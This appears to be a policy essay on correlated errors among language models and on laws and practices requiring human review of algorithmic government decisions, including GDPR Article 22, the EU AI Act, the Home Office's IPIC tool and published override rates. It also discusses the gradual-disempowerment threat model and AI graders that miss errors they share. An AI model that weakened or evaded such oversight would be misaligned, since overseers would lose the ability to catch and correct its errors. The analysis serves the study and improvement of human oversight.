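A baseline of random choice makes models' agreement on wrong answers look more unusual than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would converge on them too. If the answer key contains mistakes, two good models will also appear to share errors when both are right. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are compared.

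*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even closer match on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The models may also have seen some of the answers in their training data.

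Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using 20 language models to rate real CVs against job descriptions. In one version, each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers had each picked a quarter of applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% shouldn't be read as the share wrongly excluded.

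In another version, employers had jobs to fill and could keep making offers. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the employers used one model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. But sending more applications helped less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one if employers chose at random, and only about twice as likely if they all used the same model. Employers did worst with a single shared model and best with the latest models from several companies, which made similar errors but fewer of them.

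Shared errors also make it less useful to have one AI check another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The bias was often greater when both models came from the same company. At the software firm He and colleagues studied, AI tools review most AI-written code. Such reviews may still catch many faults, but they are less likely to catch errors the reviewing AI would also make.

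Institutions can share errors without AI too. Five human recruiters may share a prejudice against foreign names, so the example's figure of 1 in 100,000 is probably far too low for people as well. Variety also has drawbacks, as the differences between the companies in Medicare's WISeR programme suggest. A single tool would at least treat patients alike, and any error that somebody found could be corrected everywhere at once.

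### Could sensible delegations add up to a loss of control?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the concern to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose most of their influence over institutions through a long series of individually sensible decisions, without any AI seizing power.

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so people have power beyond their votes. They can strike, resign or refuse an order. As AI becomes able to do more of the work, an organisation that keeps people in their jobs may lose out to one that replaces them. Each replacement saves money or improves a service, but it also gives the institution one less reason to do what people want. People's loss of influence in one area can then spread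 to others, for example if companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence the law.

Liu and colleagues present their experiments as evidence for this hypothesis. The experiments support at most one part of it, that people may find it harder to take back work they have handed over. Participants worked on fractions for a quarter of an hour, which doesn't test whether governments will stop listening to voters.

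One objection is that delegating work isn't the same as giving up control. Ministers rely on civil servants, and shareholders rely on managers, without losing all their influence. An AI that reliably did what people wanted could even increase their influence, but the gain might go to only some of them. When DOGE used ChatGPT to justify cancelling humanities grants, power moved from the responsible official to DOGE's staff. This case is better evidence that AI can help a few people bypass others than that humans as a whole are losing influence.

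People have also stopped automated systems that did harm. Australia ended Robodebt, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Defenders of the argument can reply that the harm in these cases was visible and officials could still manage without the systems. Both may be false of a tool that has run a benefits office for 20 years.

A deeper objection is that institutions serve people partly for reasons other than needing their labour or taxes. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one after oil wealth made its government less dependent on taxpayers. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on its people. But Norway still needed people to do nearly all of its work, so it isn't a test of the more extreme change that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

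The argument is also hard to disprove, because almost any new use of AI could count as another small step, so it needs predictions that could fail. An agency could switch off its AI tool in a few randomly chosen offices each year and see whether staff could still do the work. If the argument is right, results should worsen from year to year rather than hold steady. Researchers could also study what happens when a court, a minister or voters call for a change in how an institution treats people. If heavily automated agencies made such changes as quickly and fully as others, that would be good evidence that people were still in charge.

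A fall in overrides would be much weaker evidence, because the tool might simply have improved. To find out whether it had improved or staff were just deferring to it, an agency would need to have people decide some cases without it. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, could randomly select some disability claims for its staff to keep preparing themselves.

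## Rules that require human review and how the review is carried out

Governments that worry about unchecked AI outputs usually respond by requiring a person to check them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, official guidelines and manuals that do this. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, so how review works in practice depends largely on how courts read the rules and how agencies design the software their staff use.

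### What the laws demand

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. An organisation may not make a decision about someone "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit or a job. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then there must be safeguards, which normally include the right to have a person review the decision.

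In 2026, a European data protection authority applied this rule to a company whose software deactivated the accounts of people who earned money on an online platform, according to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*. The software deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and no person assessed the cases. The authority imposed a substantial fine, which the company can still appeal.

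The case against the company was straightforward because nobody had reviewed any of the outputs. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve each output. EU guidance tries to prevent this by stating that oversight must be more than a "token gesture".

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave that person a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave applicants unable to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

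After SCHUFA, the presence of a loan officer isn't enough to avoid Article 22, but the court didn't define how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said a low score led to refusal almost every time. However, lenders might have refused the same people for other reasons. A bank could measure the score's effect by hiding it from staff for a random sample of applications and comparing those decisions with the rest.

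The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and immigration. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret an output, ignore or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some facial recognition systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

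The AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that a human overseer must catch. The EU has postponed the Act's oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Britain inherited Article 22 and then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations can automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, provided they tell the person, let her respond, and let her get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Ministers can specify what counts as meaningful involvement, and the data protection regulator is working with them towards a statutory code on automated decisions, according to WiredGov's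 *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*.

The US federal rules for high-impact uses of AI apply whether or not a person reviews the output, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards by adding a token reviewer. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies can depend on whether there is a reviewer, which gives organisations more reason to add a token one.

A narrower rule took effect in Arizona in July 2026. Before a health insurer refuses a claim as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review it individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Software can still approve claims on its own. The requirement resembles the sign-off that Medicare's WISeR programme requires for refusals, but the reference to independent judgement gives patients more grounds to challenge a refusal if a doctor merely clicks through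 a list. The Arizona law doesn't set a minimum time for the review.

### Green's objection

Green argues that these rules assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that nobody has properly tested this assumption. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do. They then ask the same staff to identify its mistakes, which is harder than making a prediction unaided. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem one of the "ironies of automation".

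Green argues that the usual remedies don't fix the problems with human review. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and in one experiment people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its errors. A reviewer who tries to weigh other factors may still give extra weight to whatever the algorithm measures. In simulated sentencing and bail decisions, risk scores led people to care more about risk without noticing the change in their priorities.

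Green also argues that requiring human review does harm if reviewers can't catch errors, because the requirement makes a faulty tool look safe enough to use. Green's best example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors and biases but let judges consult it when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

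The rules also affect who gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they had chosen to give investigators an unreliable tool. Austria's employment service defended an algorithm that sorts jobseekers in a similar way. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected.

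Green concludes that officials who wouldn't trust a tool to decide alone should improve it or stop using it, rather than rely on a reviewer to make up for its faults. The newer studies of bail judges and Swedish caseworkers support Green's doubts about reviewers, but the conclusion goes too far, because a tool that is unfit to make a decision can still help someone else make it. Colorado's child welfare score left out the new allegation, which is a good reason not to let it decide alone, yet teams seem to have protected children better with it than without it.

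Green's argument is therefore stronger against treating human review as proof of safety than against review itself. It would also be weaker if a tool made obvious errors that staff could check in the file, and Green accepts that workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores.

### What a reviewer can provide besides accuracy

Defenders of human review can reply that, besides catching errors, it makes decisions easier to challenge. Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan because her credit file contains another person's debt. A loan officer who has to write down the reason may not notice the mistake, but the applicant will when she reads the explanation. A written reason also gives an appeal body something to examine, and a named official can be questioned. The lawsuit over the humanities grants revealed as much as it did partly because Justin Fox had to explain ChatGPT's answers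 under oath.

There is also a moral argument for human review, which would apply even if review did not change the error rate. Some philosophers think that justice in an individual case requires someone to consider the circumstances of the person affected, and studies that Green cites found that people consider it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

However, an organisation can give reasons and offer a human appeal without having anyone approve each output first. It can also have someone approve each output and offer neither, as happened with the humanities grants. The reply is a good argument for a right to reasons and appeal, but a weaker one for requiring a person to approve each output.

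Appeals begin only after a decision has gone wrong, and many people lack the knowledge or money to use them. Green's point about blame also applies here. A junior official with 200 cases a day may be formally responsible, but she didn't choose the software or set the workload, and the people who did should have to defend those choices.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

Britain's Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies the department's own rules to people's records, then recommends which immigration action staff should consider next and ranks the cases. A caseworker accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.

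The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about IPIC. Its article *Automating the hostile environment* reports that caseworkers must explain why they reject one of the software's recommendations but not why they accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop busy staff from approving everything when approval is less work.

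The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled on whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret. In it, the Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones, and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It says accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because someone must still enter it in the main casework system. It also says it checks a random sample of its data and rules every year.

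The ICO accepted this explanation and let the department withhold the remaining details. The dispute was about secrecy, so the decision doesn't show that the reviews are effective. The notice relies on the Home Office's statements and user guides, and gives no figures on what caseworkers do. The absence of a target is somewhat reassuring, but a caseworker can accept nearly everything even without one.

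Requiring staff to explain only rejections probably pushes them towards acceptance, although nobody has published a test of how much. With IPIC, this also favours enforcement, because a caseworker must do extra work before setting aside an action against a migrant. In Arizona, by contrast, the extra work is required before an insurer refuses a patient. However, Green lists written justification for overrides among the measures that deserve testing, because it could discourage careless ones. The reasons can also reveal faults in a tool, and in Sweden they helped researchers separate good overrides from bad ones. The Home Office could keep these benefits and reduce the bias by also asking for a short reason on a random sample of acceptances.

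The difference in time limits is harder to interpret. Privacy International thinks it discourages scrutiny, and it does give staff or their managers longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. But it could also make rejection feel less risky, because a caseworker has time to correct a mistaken rejection. The clearer problem is that a caseworker who realises too late that she accepted a bad recommendation can't change her decision in IPIC. How serious this is depends on how easily she can stop the action in the main casework system.

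In August 2025, Privacy International asked the ICO to stop the Home Office from using IPIC and a related tool for reviewing the GPS tags that some migrants must wear. The summary *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* says the tagging tool calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time someone must wear an ankle tag. Staff used this tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. If caseworkers can't change the score, the complaint about the tagging tool is stronger than the one about IPIC, because the score alone would determine that minimum time.

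The legal dispute over IPIC is whether weak human review makes its recommendations solely automated decisions under Article 22. The Home Office's best answer is that IPIC determines only which case a caseworker looks at, not whether someone gets bail or has an application refused. Privacity International notes that the training materials mention bail conditions, deportations and applications under the EU Settlement Scheme. Both could be right, since the software might suggest that a caseworker consider deporting someone without recommending the final decision. Attention from immigration enforcement still has consequences, and a caseworker who reviews a ranked list can't easily tell whether the ranking is fair.

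IPIC also does badly on the other benefits of review. According to Privacy International, people receive no information about how the tool affects their case. They may get reasons for a later decision and be able to appeal, but they are unlikely to challenge a recommendation they don't know exists.

The ICO has announced no decision on the complaint. Computer Weekly's headline describes the regulator as investigating, but the article covers only the complaint. In November 2026 an ICO spokesperson said it was "actively engaging" with the Home Office on immigration matters, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*, but the statement wasn't specifically about IPIC. Critics accuse the regulator of leaving thousands of other complaints unexamined (Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026)), so the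 lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way. Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026), a report for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, still lists the tool among the department's current systems.

### Reading published override rates

Other public bodies have at least let outsiders learn how often staff depart from the software.

| System | What staff could change | Override rate |
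|---|---|---|
| Poland's profiling of unemployed people | The category that determined what help someone could get | 0.58% |
| RisCanvi, in Catalonia's prisons | A prisoner's risk level | 3.2% |
| VioGén, used by Spanish police | The risk level of a victim of domestic violence, but only upwards | About 5% |
| Sweden's employment service | The recommendation for or against a programme | 13.5% |
| Allegheny County's child welfare office | A default decision to investigate | 39% |

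The Polish figure comes from the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Spanish one from an outside audit by the Eticas Foundation. The RisCanvi figure is widely cited, but it covers only recorded disagreements.

The rates in the table measure different things, so they can't be read as a ranking from rubber-stamping to independence. In Poland, Catalonia and Spain, staff also helped supply the answers from which the software calculated its result. A counsellor who thought someone needed more help could perhaps have recorded an answer differently, and the statistics would not have counted that as an override. Spanish police can't lower a VioGén risk level. This protects victims from an officer who underestimates the danger, but it also means that the 5% includes no corrections of levels that were too high.

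A low override rate does put a ceiling on how many errors staff can have caught. Let r be the share of all outputs that they override and p the tool's accuracy. Even if every override is correct, staff catch at most r of the 1−p outputs that are wrong. So

share of wrong outputs caught ≤ r / (1−p).

If Poland's software had put 10% of people in the wrong category, counsellors' overrides could have corrected at most 5.8% of those errors. If it was wrong for only 0.5% of people, the overrides could have corrected every error. The low override rate is therefore alarming only if there is reason to think the software made many errors. Critics had reason to think so, because it used a short questionnaire to sort people with complicated lives into three categories. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found a fault in the system's legal basis.

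Sweden's algorithm was right in 68% of cases, and caseworkers overrode 13.5% of its recommendations, so they could have caught at most 42% of its errors. They actually caught less than that, because many of their overrides were wrong.

A high rate of rejected recommendations doesn't prove that staff review them well. Under guidance from the EU and Britain's regulator, according to Green, a process may count as solely automated if staff agree with the software too often. An agency could pass this test by telling staff to reject one in ten recommendations, whether or not the recommendations are correct.

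### Changes that agencies can test

Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to show evidence that its proposed form of review works, and then to get public approval. Much of that evidence doesn't exist yet, and some of it can come only from real offices. An agency could collect that part in a limited trial that randomly assigns cases or teams to different ways of working.

An agency can easily change whether staff see the software's output before or after making their own judgement. Experiments suggest that people use advice better if they first commit to their own view, but the experience of Douglas County's child welfare teams was less encouraging. An agency could test this by showing the output at the start for half its cases and after a first judgement for the rest. It would need to count correct recommendations that staff rejected as well as wrong ones they accepted. Recording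 the first judgement would also show how often the output changed people's minds.

Planting errors would show how often reviewers miss a mistake, which override rates can't. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells the screener soon afterwards. The Home Office could add fictional files to IPIC's queue, such as one with a recommendation to return someone whose appeal is still pending. No real person would be at risk as long as the department removed each file before anyone acted on it. If staff caught half of 200 planted errors, the estimated miss rate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. The planted errors would have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, because reviewers who easily spot crude errors might still miss subtle ones.

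A minimum review time would rule out the most extreme practices, like the 1.2 seconds per claim that Cigna's doctors allegedly spent. Reviewers might still not use the time to think, and people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment were poor at telling good answers from bad even without a time limit. The rule would mainly work by limiting workload. At ten minutes a case, a reviewer can handle at most 48 in an eight-hour day, so a manager who assigns 200 is asking the reviewer to break the rule. A trial could compare error rates at two, five and ten minutes to find where extra time stops helping.

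Feedback is promising because, in the same experiment, pay and immediate feedback together led people to reject more wrong answers. Officials seldom get feedback, but an agency could provide some by planting files whose correct answers it already knows and telling reviewers at once whether they were right.

Staff also need a way to report errors to whoever can correct the data. The Home Office launched a border watchlist system called Helios in October 2024 without a proper way for officers to report wrong information about people. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer change the records. Officers got a reporting form a year later. By March 2026, they had raised more than 6,500 incidents and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*.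 Meanwhile, some people had faced extra border checks because of wrong data. Many officers could evidently spot these errors, so a test of human review that covered only their judgement would have missed the main fault, which was the lack of a proper way to report them.

Independent checks of outputs that staff have accepted are just as important, but agencies tend to do few of them. The Home Office also uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews. In its pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete and had to be removed. The department gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the department's experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced from then up to July, and that the error rate in sampled summaries was higher than in the pilot. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions,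 but it bases its account on ministers' answers and official disclosures.

The 0.3% sample may be large enough, because a sample's precision depends mainly on how many cases it contains. If the tool had produced 20,000 summaries (an invented number), the experts would have read 60, which would make it hard to distinguish a true error rate of 9% from one of 3% or 15%. The experts would also need to choose the summaries at random and compare each with the full transcript.

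Agencies could publish the results of such checks alongside their override rates. For a tool like IPIC, a useful report would say how many recommendations officials accepted and rejected, and how many in each group turned out to be right. Where later events don't show whether a recommendation was right, a second official could judge a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation or the first official's decision. She could still be wrong, but the software wouldn't have influenced her. These totals wouldn't show people how to avoid a recommendation, so they wouldn't raise the concern the Home Office has about publishing IPIC's rules, which it says would help people evade immigration control.
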